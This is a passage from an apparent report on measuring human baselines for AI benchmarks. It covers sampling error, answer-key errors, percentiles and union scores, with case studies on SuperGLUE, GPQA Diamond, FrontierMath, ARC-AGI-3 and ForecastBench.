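The usual safeguard is an attention check, a simple question that catches people who aren't reading, but chatbots pass these easily. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes as well. They detected no AI use in a group of 50 people on Prolific whom they had asked not to use it, but fewer than five of the 50 people in the comparison group showed signs of it, so the difference could be chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the data worse. Other researchers no longer crowdsource some work and collect answers in-house instead, according to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026).

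### Training, pay, time and tools

Practice raises scores, and researchers may also use it to select people. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, describe this kind of selection for six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks from 2019. Workers first did practice items, and only those who scored at or above the median went on to the real test. The leaderboard's human baseline for these tasks therefore describes roughly the better half of the workers who finished the practice.

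Pay affects how hard people try. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, so workers who rush earn more per hour. Cowley and colleagues timed their task in a pilot, then set a price that came to roughly $15 an hour. On SuperGLUE the hourly rate ranged from $3.60 for one reading task to $23.75 for the six tasks above. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay reduced some of the human scores. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in difficulty and in how workers qualified, so we can't tell from the scores how much pay mattered.

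Time limits and fatigue lower the score too. SQuAD1.1, a reading test with questions about Wikipedia articles, advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds each. Participants in *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of awareness in language models, had up to five hours of questions. Models don't get tired, so researchers who aren't interested in fatigue should split such a session or shuffle the questions to keep the same ones from always coming last. For long practical tasks, researchers can use the time people take as the baseline, as METR does.

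Participants score higher when they can use tools. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* let participants use the internet and AI tools as long as they did not rely exclusively on AI. That suits a study of human-AI complementarity, but the resulting baseline is for people working with AI and doesn't show what they can do alone.

### Drop-outs and exclusions

People who find a test hard are more likely to give up, so a baseline that averages only those who finished is too high. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) ran two online studies of group decisions. In one, 204 of 258 recruits finished, and in the other, 675 of 796 did, so 21% and 15% did not finish. If 21% of participants dropped out of a benchmark test and would have scored 20 points below the others, the average of those who finished would be about four points too high ($0.21 \times 20 = 4.2$).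 The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 has this bias by design, because it counts actions only from players who finished the level.

Counting every unfinished question as wrong understates human performance, since some people leave because of a bad connection or a phone call. The best approach is to fix a rule in advance and report the result both with and without the people who dropped out. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* took this approach. Its 240 participants played in rooms of 20, and the software repeated a player's last choice if time ran out. Three time-outs in a row counted as dropping out. The main analysis kept everyone, and a second, preregistered analysis excluded rooms with at least two early drop-outs, which removed only one of the twelve rooms.

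Researchers also exclude people who weren't trying. *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark of workplace decisions, included dummy scenarios with instructions to pick a particular answer. Excluding workers who fail such a check legitimately raises the human score, but excluding them for getting the real questions wrong would inflate it and make the baseline meaningless.

### Scoring

Researchers can average individuals' scores, or have several people answer each question and score the majority answer. If five people are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller because people tend to make mistakes on the same questions, and when most of them are wrong, the vote discards the few correct answers. A majority score usually measures the performance of a small group, so it is unfair to compare it with the score of a model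 that had one attempt.

The result also depends on the answer key. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) took 30 questions from each of ten benchmarks of common sense and social reasoning, on subjects such as irony, dark humour and moral permissibility. Each of 240 people recruited on Prolific answered the 30 questions from one benchmark, so about 24 people answered each question. They moved a slider from 1 to 100 to show how far they agreed with an answer, instead of picking one.

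On average, only 63.5% of participants agreed with the answer key on each question. The standard deviation across questions was 21 points, and on 80 of the 300 questions fewer than half of the participants agreed with the key. Participants were also often undecided, with 58% of ratings between 20 and 80. A multiple-choice test would have required a definite answer in these cases.

The journal version, *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2026), reports data from 117 people on nine of the benchmarks. Participants now also rated their confidence, and many were confident in answers that others rejected with equal confidence. Participants' average agreement with the answer key was 69.7%. It was highest for simple ethical questions, at 88%, and lowest for judging whether a remark is supportive, at 45%. Guessing should score about 33%, because the scoring used three answer categories,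 but the paper puts it at 50% and so describes the 45% as below chance.

If people give a benchmark's official answers 70% of the time on average, a model that gives them 90% of the time would beat the human average by 20 points, but it might only have learned how the people who wrote the answer key tend to think. Ying and colleagues propose comparing the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers instead. They chose the benchmarks they studied because the questions are subjective, so their results are weak evidence about answer keys in mathematics or programming.

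### How many people are enough

Suppose ten people take a test, and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of their average is

$$SE = \frac{SD}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{15}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 4.7$$

The usual multiplier for a 95% interval is 1.96, which gives plus or minus 9.3 points. This interval is slightly too narrow because the researcher also has to estimate the standard deviation from the same ten people. The t-distribution, which allows for that, has a multiplier of 2.26 for ten people and gives plus or minus 10.7 points. If the ten people average 70%, the population average could be anywhere from about 59% to 81%, so a model that scores 78% may or may not be better than the average person.

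An interval of plus or minus five points takes about 37 people, and one of three points takes about 100.

*AwarenessBench* tested 12 high-school students, 12 doctoral students and 12 IT engineers. If the standard deviation within each group were 15 points, each group's average would be uncertain by about 9.5 points, and two averages would have to differ by almost 13 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

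Asking each person more questions doesn't solve this problem when most of the variation comes from real differences between people. *GAIN* collected 8,400 human decisions, seven for each of 1,200 scenarios, but the uncertainty depends mainly on how many different people made them. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of social behaviour in games, calls for 50 people to each do all 24 tasks. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the average for each task would be known to within about four points.

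Even a large study can understate its uncertainty by treating every answer as an independent observation. Cowley and colleagues tested 134 people on recognising unfamiliar objects and reported an interval of 94.3% to 94.8% for one type of easy question. If that interval accounted for differences between people, their scores would have a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe. The interval probably describes how precisely the study measured these 134 people. It is too narrow to predict how another 134 would score.

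### How weak baselines led to claims of superhuman language understanding

*SuperGLUE* (2019) reported that the best systems tested on the new benchmark scored nearly 20 points below people. By 2023, human scores ranked eighth on the SuperGLUE leaderboard and 30th on the SQuAD2.0 leaderboard. Many researchers concluded that machines had become superhuman at these tasks. Declerck and colleagues investigated where the human scores had come from. The table shows four of the ten SuperGLUE tasks.

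| Task | Questions that people answered | How their answers were combined | Human score | Best score among the top five systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 100 of 3,245 | Majority of five | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 500 of 3,000 | Majority of five | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | All 166 | Majority of four | 81.8 | 89.6 |
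| WiC (does a word have the same meaning twice?) | 300 of 1,400 | Average of individuals | 80.0 | 77.7 |

On BoolQ, people answered only 3% of the questions that the systems answered. The standard error of an 89% score on 100 questions is 3.1 points, so the systems' lead of 3.4 points is very weak evidence that they do better than people. Their lead on RTE is about two standard errors and may well be real, but the human score came from crowdworkers who had practised on only 20 examples.

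Chance can't easily explain the lead of almost eight points on MultiRC, but errors in the answer key may explain part of it. In one passage, an art collector dies at the age of 81. The key marks "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as correct and "81" as wrong, so a careful reader loses points. The leading systems had trained on thousands of examples from the same datasets, so they could learn patterns in the key that people had no opportunity to learn.

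Declerck and colleagues also gave six WiC questions to 25 people at a language-technology conference in Copenhagen. The majority disagreed with the answer key on three of them. The paper lists all three as dubious, so the result doesn't show how common such errors are in the whole dataset. Nangia and Bowman's 2019 study of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, provides better evidence. When they kept only the questions on which all five annotators agreed, the comparison shifted in people's favour by more than three points on average.

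The way SQuAD1.1 was scored probably made the human score too low, and the best system's lead of 8.3 points too large. The developers collected at least three answers to each question, then treated one as the human attempt and the others as the answer key. A person who highlighted a slightly different phrase from the others was therefore marked wrong.

These flaws don't prove that people were better. Declerck and colleagues admit that this claim, too, would need a proper test. The episode also isn't evidence about current models, which are much stronger than the systems of 2023. But a forecaster who had used these leaderboards to date "human-level language understanding" would have relied on human scores that were too uncertain for the purpose and, in several cases, probably too low.

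### Identical conditions or normal ones

Researchers generally agree that people and models should answer the same questions under the same scoring rule. Kang and colleagues found that human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points when questions had their original number of answer options, up to five, instead of two, so the format has to match too. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also calls for the same instructions and tools. *GAIN* came close to this by giving workers the model's prompt word for word and changing only how they entered the answer.

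Cowley and colleagues went further and tried to remove advantages that people bring from outside the test. They compared how well people and an image classifier learn a new type of object from a single example. They used computer-generated nonsense shapes, so that nobody could draw on experience, and labeled the categories with letters instead of names. They also showed people blurred reminders of the earlier pictures, so that memory limits wouldn't affect the comparison. On easy questions about a category seen only once, people scored 95.8% and the classifier 54.4%. On hard questions about categories with five examples, the classifier scored 79.6% and people 71.9%.

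This design isolates one ability well, but its results can't predict whether people or models would do better at recognising real objects, because people would then use the knowledge that the experiment removed. Strict conditions can also handicap people unintentionally. V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, has a published human score of 98.95%. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, people scored at most 60.6% on a sample of its questions, even with only two answer options. The image had a fixed size on the screen, and they couldn't zoom in. A model that scores 80% has beaten people who couldn't zoom in, which is little help in judging whether AI can replace a human inspector.

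Sometimes it would be absurd to test people and models under identical conditions. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 conference lecture, explains that in ARC, the puzzle series that preceded ARC-AGI-3, people see coloured grids, but the successful models receive the same grids as rows of digits. Showing people the digits instead would make the human score useless.

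The right test conditions depend on the question. A psychologist who wants to know whether a model has a particular ability needs tightly controlled conditions. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will be able to do some kind of work needs results from people with their normal tools and enough time, and from a model with the harness it would have in use. In both cases the report has to state how the human and model conditions differed. McCaslin and colleagues' standard requires this, as well as a description of the resources people had. It also asks for a justification if the human figure is not an average or not the same measure as the model's score. Declerck and colleagues also want the pay, the training and every individual answer to be public, so that others can recalculate the baseline with a different scoring rule.

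### Whether good baselines are worth the cost

The most common objection to collecting human baselines is the cost. Ying and colleagues concede that collecting human data takes time and money and may slow the development of large benchmarks. For short tests, though, the cost is modest. The 424 participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* earned £15 an hour and took 53 minutes on average, so their wages came to about £5,700 before platform fees. Each participant answered about 18 questions, which works out to roughly 74 pence per answer.

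Experts cost more. At $150 an hour, a study the size of *AwarenessBench*, with 36 people for five hours each, would cost $27,000. Running GPT-6 Astra once on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness cost about the same, so organisations that pay for such runs can afford a decent human baseline, which can be reused for every later model.

The objection is much stronger for long tasks. Hiring 36 experts at the same rate for a 40-hour week each costs $216,000, and if each works on a different task, that may buy only one attempt per task. In rare specialities, there may not be 36 experts willing to take part.

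Researchers can save money by testing people on a sample of the questions. *AwarenessBench* used 153 of its 14,381, chosen to match the difficulty of the full set. This works if the researchers also score the models on the same sample, which SuperGLUE did not do for most tasks. Where no baseline is feasible, McCaslin and colleagues accept another point of reference, such as expert judgment, if the developer explains why. An expert's guess about how people would do is a poor substitute for testing them, but it is more useful than a number given without explanation.

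Another objection is that comparing AI with human scores is misleading because AI is so unlike people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that psychologists calibrate their tests on a particular human population, and that nobody has shown that the scores mean the same thing for AI. A person who does well on a reasoning test can usually reason well elsewhere, whereas a model may have used a shortcut.

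People and AI models with equal scores could still differ in understanding. The essay on "alien" intelligences describes a study in which researchers gave people and three AI models, including OpenAI's o3, simple ARC-style puzzles and asked for the rule behind each answer. When they solved a puzzle, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, and the models did so about 70% of the time. However, these models are now old, and the rule a model states may not be the one it used.

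In reply, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* compares human data to the fixed points of a thermometer. The choice of the Celsius scale is arbitrary, but once it exists, anyone can use it to measure the temperature of anything. This is a good defence of using people to set a scale, but the critics are right that it doesn't justify assuming that a model with a person's score has that person's other abilities. Forecasters can predict when a model's score will pass the human score without that assumption. Predicting what the model will be able to do at work depends on it, so forecasters who do this should look for evidence from the work itself.

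*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that testing AI alone against people alone steers developers towards replacing workers, and it proposes measuring how well people and AI perform together. That would be useful, but researchers would still need human baselines, because they can't tell how much AI adds to a team without knowing how well the people do on their own.

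## Human performance as a distribution

Even a carefully measured human baseline usually appears in reports as one number, which can't show how much people differ. Suppose ten people take a test and score 35%, 40%, 45%, 45%, 50%, 55%, 60%, 70%, 85% and 95%, and a model scores 74%. Whether the model has reached "human level" depends on how the report summarises the ten people:

| Measure | Human score | Model at 74% |
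|---|---|---|
| Mean | 58% | 16 points ahead |
| Median (the middle of the ranking) | 52.5% | 21.5 points ahead |
| Percentile (the share of people the model beats) | | 80th |
| Best individual | 95% | 21 points behind |
| Committee (the group agrees on one answer per question) | 80%, say | 6 points behind |
| Union (questions that at least one person solved) | 100%, say | 26 points behind |

The last two human scores are assumed, because they depend on who solved which question. Researchers can calculate a union score only if they keep each person's answer to every question, and a committee score also requires a voting rule or a discussion.

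The best individual's score rises with the number of people tested, just as the top score on a leaderboard rises with the number of models. If human scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, the best of ten people will on average score 23 points above the mean, and the best of 100 about 38 points above it.

The union can rise much faster. If $k$ people each solve a question with probability $p$, and their successes are independent, the chance that at least one of them solves it is

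$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If ten people guessed every answer on a four-option test, their union (the share of questions that at least one of them got right) would be about 94% ($1-0.75^{10}$). Nobody could get that score by choosing among their guesses without already knowing which ones were right.

A human tier is a named level of skill, such as average adult, domain expert or committee of experts. A tier alone is ambiguous, since "expert level" may mean the average expert or the best of fifty experts.

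### Scaling scores to a human level

Charts of AI progress often rescale each benchmark so that human performance is at zero. The best-known chart of this kind came with Dynabench, a platform launched in 2021 for benchmarks that keep changing. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023) updated it and gives the formula:

$$\text{scaled score} = \frac{x-h}{|x_0-h|}$$

Here $x$ is the model's score, $h$ is the human score and $x_0$ is the starting point, the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. A scaled score of −1 means no progress since then, and 0 means that the model has matched the human score. With a starting point of 20% and a model at 74%, three possible human scores give these results:

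| Human score | Model at 74% | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.35 | +1.00 |
| 80% | −0.10 | +0.33 |
| 90% | −0.23 | +0.14 |

The three human scores could easily belong to the average person, the average expert and a committee on the same test. Which one is used determines whether the model is above or below "human level", and also what scores above zero mean. If the human score is 60%, a model at +0.14 has covered a seventh of the distance from 60% to a perfect score, but if the human score is 90%, +0.14 is a perfect score.

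The starting point affects how steep the curve looks, but not when it crosses zero. A forecaster estimating when the crossing will happen therefore needs to be careful mainly about the human score.

### GPQA Diamond and its two expert scores

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, has at least two expert baselines. The paper that introduced GPQA reported scores of about 81% for experts and 22% for skilled people from other fields, who could search the web. In 2024 OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the same questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a news article quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

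The way the questions were chosen probably explains much of the gap. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) says that a question entered the Diamond set only if both expert testers answered it correctly and most of the non-experts answered it wrongly. Strictly applied, this rule would put the experts at 100%, so the developers must have let in some questions that an expert got wrong. But the rule still favors questions that the experts answered correctly, and some of those answers will have been correct by luck.

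Suppose, for example, that experts have a 90% chance of correctly answering each question in one half of a pool and a 40% chance for each question in the other half, for an average of 65%. Two experts answer every question, and the developer keeps the ones both got right, which are 81% of the easy half and 16% of the hard half. The two experts score 100% on the selected questions, but a new expert would score only about 82%.

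The same selection pushes the non-experts' score down. They scored 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing, although they had web access and spent over half an hour per question on average. Selecting questions because non-experts failed them is enough to explain a score below chance, though tempting wrong answers could also produce one. On GPQA as a whole, experts scored 65% and non-experts 34%.

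New experts should therefore score between 65% and 81% on the Diamond questions, and OpenAI's 70% falls within that range. OpenAI stood to benefit from a low human score, because it was announcing that its new model had beaten the experts. Its recruits may also have been less well matched to the questions. Even so, 70% is the better estimate of how an expert would score, because nobody used these experts' answers to select the questions.

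Whether AI had passed the experts on GPQA by September 2024 depends on which expert score is used. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 scored 77.3% with one attempt per question. The starting point is 39%, which was GPT-4's score when GPQA came out, according to OpenAI. o1's scaled score is +0.24 if experts are at 70%, which puts it ahead of them, and −0.09 if they are at 81%, which puts it behind.

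It no longer matters for current models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks first on Vals AI's archived *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard with 95.45%, well above both expert scores.

### A percentile depends on the comparison group

Percentiles avoid some of these problems because they place a model within the whole range of human scores. But the same score can have very different percentiles in different groups. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced a score around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, which people in many US states take to become lawyers. Eric Martinez, then a PhD candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recalculated the percentile for several groups:

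| Comparison group | Overall percentile | Essay percentile |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | About 90th | |
| July test-takers in Illinois | 68th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 42nd |
| People who passed | 48th | 15th |

GPT-4 looked good against the February group because many of them had failed in July and were retaking the exam. Boing Boing's *ChatGPT not that great at bar exam after all* (2024) focused on the lowest number, the 15th percentile on essays. But that number compares GPT-4 only with people who passed, a group selected for high scores. This comparison is appropriate for judging GPT-4 against new lawyers, but not for estimating its rank among everyone who takes the exam.

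The researchers behind the original estimate rejected Martinez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Some of the revised percentiles also depend on statistical assumptions. The basic criticism is still sound, because a group with many repeat takers does not represent lawyers or first-time candidates well. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the case is useful mainly as a warning about percentiles.

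OpenAI's own results in programming show an even larger gap. A version of o1 trained for programming contests beat 93% of competitors on Codeforces, a contest site that anyone can join. It ranked at the 49th percentile in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, to which countries send their best school students. The tasks and rules differed, but most of the gap is probably due to the Olympiad's much stronger competitors.

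The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) ranks models within a group of experts, and does it more carefully. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, asked virologists to answer questions chosen to match the specialties they had named. It then compared each virologist with the models on that person's own questions, so nobody gained or lost by getting an easier set. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports these results from 2025:

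| Test-taker | Score | Percentile among virologists |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, average | 22.1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75th |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81st |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | 94th |

The models' scores are for the whole test, but their percentiles are based only on the matched questions. Each virologist answered only part of the test, so luck affected individual scores considerably. This tends to pull percentiles towards the middle, because a better model will sometimes score below a lucky expert. The true percentiles of these models are, if anything, higher.

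The VCT's answer key is itself a second tier of human performance, because each right answer is the consensus of a few virologists. Individual experts matched that consensus only 22% of the time, even in their own specialties, while o3 matched it 43.8% of the time. A reader who saw only o3's score might conclude that it was well short of expert level, when it had beaten nearly all of the individual experts. But where the consensus is wrong, a model loses points for answering correctly. SecureBio found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key, and now asks how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

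Later reports can easily omit the distribution of human scores. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives only an average expert score, 21.1%, as the human reference for the text-only part of the VCT. Readers can use this average to tell whether a model beats the typical virologist, but not whether it beats 60% of virologists or all of them.

### The average team and the union

Epoch AI held a contest at MIT in 2025 to find a human baseline for FrontierMath, its benchmark of 300 very hard mathematics problems. The roughly forty participants were either experts or undergraduates with outstanding competition records. They formed eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write programs, but not use generative AI. Epoch AI offered prizes of up to $1,000 to motivate them.

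Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team solved 19% of the problems and that 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini, at medium reasoning effort, solved 22%, more than the average team but less than all the teams combined.

The model's lead over the average team is too small to matter. The model solved five of the 23 problems and the average team solved about 4.4, and the standard error of the model's score is almost nine percentage points. The gap between 22% and 35% is also only three problems.

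If eight teams had each solved a random 19% of the problems, together they would have solved about 81%. They actually solved 35%, so the teams mostly solved the same problems, and nearly two-thirds of the set was out of reach for all of them in the time they had. This was partly because no team had experts in all four advanced subjects.

A union of eight teams should be compared with eight attempts by a model, because both get several chances. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems on the main benchmark in one run, 43% in at least one of eight runs and 46% in at least one of 32. Comparing the human union with a single run would have made people look much stronger than comparing it with eight runs.

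Epoch AI then tried to estimate a human score for the full benchmark. Research-level problems made up 70% of the contest but 40% of FrontierMath, so Epoch AI reweighted the results by difficulty. This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the union's to 52%. Epoch AI considered a baseline between 30% and 50% the most informative.

That range is probably too high. The same reweighting predicts that o4-mini would score 37% on the full benchmark, but it scored 19%. If the method overstates human scores by the same factor, the average team would get about 15% and the union about 27%. The contest also favoured people because Epoch AI had picked problems that needed less background or suited the participants' fields. But more time would have raised their scores. Participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while the model took 5 to 20 minutes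 on each problem.

A later audit makes the human scores even less certain. According to Digital Applied (2026), Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the original FrontierMath problems. If the contest problems were typical, about ten of the 23 had an error, and a team or model could have lost credit for a correct answer. On the corrected version released in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scores about 88% on the hardest tier, so the contest is no longer useful as a target, but it can help date when AI matched such teams.

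### What "humans solve 100%" means on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation says that ARC-AGI-3 is "100% solvable by humans". This figure combines the results of different people, and it follows from how the foundation selected the games. About ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. It revised or dropped the others.

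ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the number of plays and full solves for each of the 25 public games. People finished 145 of the 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. The private games are harder.

The two-person rule is a weak guarantee. If only one in ten people can finish a game, there is still a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers will finish it. The foundation tested 414 candidate games for 135 places, so some games that most people can't finish will have passed by luck. For the same reason, new players would probably do slightly worse than the original testers, as happened with the experts on GPQA Diamond.

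The typical person would also score below 100% because the human baseline comes only from players who finished the level. A person scored by the same rules as a model would lose credit for every level they didn't finish and every level where they took more actions than the baseline.

The data allow an upper limit for five public games, each of which had exactly ten players. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which for the average player was:

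| Game | Players who finished | Highest possible average score |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| ar25 | 5 of 10 | 74% |
| vc33 | 6 of 10 | 71% |
| ft09 | 4 of 10 | 46% |
| ka59 | 3 of 10 | 44% |

The average of these limits is 67%, and the players' actual scores must have been lower because many used more actions than the baseline. Their completion rate of 56% was also above the average for the public games. So Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 81.2% on the harder semi-private games in the standard harness, probably already scores higher than the average person. A reader who took "humans solve 100%" as the human score would conclude the model was still 19 points behind.

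Some of the failures were due to a lack of effort. Participants had 90 minutes and were paid about $130 for coming plus $5 for each game they finished, so they could earn more by abandoning a hard game and starting another. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than 5.9 minutes, although people could play for at least 20 minutes. With more time and a reason to persist, they would have finished more games. The 42% is therefore a fair estimate of performance in these sessions but underestimates what people can do.

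The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* found the same problem in the two earlier tests of the series. On ARC-AGI-2, the "100%" on the leaderboard meant that at least two people had solved each task at least in part. On ARC-AGI-1, a study of 1,729 online workers found a large gap between the average worker's score and the share of tasks solved by at least one of ten workers.

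| Test | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation tasks | 64% | 99% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private tasks | 53% or lower | 100%, by selection |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | 42% of plays finished | 100%, by selection |
| FrontierMath contest | 19% | 35% |

The foundation's claim is reasonable for its original purpose of showing that the games need no special knowledge and that ordinary people can solve them. It also gives AI a meaningful target, since a score of 100% requires a model to finish every game about as efficiently as the people who succeeded. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. A test-taker that does this across all the games is much better at them than the typical person.

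### AI and superforecasters on ForecastBench

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, so they form a tier near the top of the human range. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with AI on ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about the future. The benchmark's dataset questions are about regularly updated statistics, such as share prices, and a program generates them from templates. Its market questions come from forecasting platforms and are more often about one-off events.

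Each forecast is a probability, $f$. The Brier score is the average of $(f-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Since March 2026 the institute has reported a Brier Index, on which a perfect forecaster gets 100% and one who always answers 50% gets 50%. The published figures fit the formula $100 \times (1-\sqrt{B})$, where $B$ is the Brier score.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with a search for recent information. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above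 the superforecasters.

"Indistinguishable" is a weaker result than it sounds, because it can mean either that two forecasters are equally good or that too few questions have resolved to tell them apart. For Cassi AI the p-value was 0.41, which means that a difference at least as large as the one observed would be common if the two were equally accurate. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind it was between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute acknowledges that the results fit parity better than superiority.

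*What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* had already raised several objections in the spring. Its publisher, Good Judgment, sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in their reputation. The most serious objection is that people and AI did not answer the same questions. The superforecasters answered theirs in mid-2024, and comparing them with AI systems on current questions relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute agrees that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

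Good Judgment also complains that the study gave its forecasters many questions and little time, did not have them work in teams, and did not let them update their answers. About eight people answered each question on average, compared with at least 16 in a basic commission from the company. These conditions probably made the human score lower than the best a well-run team could achieve. But the benchmark uses the median of the group's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasters. An AI system that matched that median would probably be more accurate than the typical individual superforecaster.

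Another objection is that a system can score well by copying a good market, without much forecasting ability. When GPT-4.5 received the current market forecast in its prompt, its predictions had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's, and 26 of 122 were identical. This hardly matters to someone who only wants accurate predictions, but they shouldn't expect the same accuracy on questions that have no market.

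One objection is now out of date. In April, Good Judgment stressed the superforecasters' lead on market questions, where their index was 80.3 against 75.8 for the best AI, but three months later Cassi AI was ahead. Chance may have helped. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey respondent who expected that, with so many systems tested, one would eventually pass the superforecasters' score by luck. Luck would explain a narrow lead by one system, but not a general rise that brought several companies' systems close to the superforecasters.

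### A representative adult or an expert

In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers proposed replacing the single human score with the AI system's position in the distribution of human scores. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. A representative sample of adults would take the same tests as the AI system, and the result for each faculty would be the percentage of adults the system outperforms. Google also launched a contest to design tests for five of the faculties, because good ones did not exist.

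The main benefit is that a weakness in one faculty stays visible. *A Definition of AGI* instead sets one target, the abilities of a well-educated adult. It combines results from ten domains into an overall score, which is 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. These totals are easy to track over time, but they don't show what share of adults a model outperforms in any domain.

The proposal sets two milestones, scoring above the median on all ten faculties and scoring at the 99th percentile on all ten. Both are more demanding than they look, because a single weak faculty is enough to miss them. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is larger, but it is still well below half. A system could therefore be more capable overall than the typical adult and still miss the first milestone.

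The sample also has to be large. With 100 people, the percentile of a system at the median has a standard error of five percentile points, by the same formula as for test scores. The top of the range is harder to measure, because a sample of 200 adults contains only about two people above the 99th percentile. The researchers used the 99th percentile instead of the best individual's score because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to quantify. They warn that even a representative sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability.

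For specialised work, an AI's percentile among adults stops being informative long before the AI is good enough to do the work. Skilled non-experts scored only 34% on GPQA with web access, so most adults would do little better than guess. A model that scored 50% and one that scored 95% would both be at about the 99th percentile, although the first would be worse than most experts and the second better. To address this, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* defines levels by how rare success is among the world's population, so that each level is harder than the last by a constant factor. But a sample of ordinary adults contains few people at the upper levels, so the paper has to use language models to extrapolate from existing test data.

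Expert tiers work better there but are much less useful for abilities that nearly everyone has. Nobody is a professional at remembering a conversation or noticing an obstacle, so a representative sample is the natural comparison. Tiers also depend heavily on who counts as an expert and how researchers recruit them, whereas different teams can sample the adult population by the same rule.

A forecaster should therefore choose the comparison group to fit the forecasting question. The representative sample suits questions about general human-level ability, such as whether an assistant will have any weakness that most adults don't have. For a question about replacing or assisting virologists, the group should be virologists, and the useful result is the AI's percentile among them on test questions from their own specialties.

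## How to tell whether a benchmark is nearly solved

People call a benchmark "solved" in at least four senses. They may mean that the best model has reached human level, that it scores close to the ceiling, that the top models score too close together to rank, or that the best model gets tasks right every time instead of most of the time. A benchmark can be solved in any one of these senses without the others, as the four invented benchmarks in the table show. Each has 10,000 tasks. Consistency is the share of tasks that the best model solves in all eight attempts, out of those it solves at least once.

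| Solved only in this sense | People's average | Ceiling | Two best models | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human level | 60% | 98% | 62%, 55% | 50% |
| Near the ceiling | 98.5% | 99% | 97%, 92% | 78% |
| Top models tied | 90% | 98% | 70.2%, 70.0% | 60% |
| Reliably correct | 90% | 98% | 70%, 60% | 99% |

In the second row, people hardly ever make mistakes, so a model can score two points below the ceiling and still do worse than they do. In the last row, the model fails about 30% of the tasks, but nearly always the same ones, so its users can learn which work to give it.

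The relevant sense of "nearly solved" depends on the decision. A buyer choosing between two models needs a test on which their scores still differ, while a company that wants to run a model unsupervised needs it to perform consistently.

### Past human level and short of the ceiling

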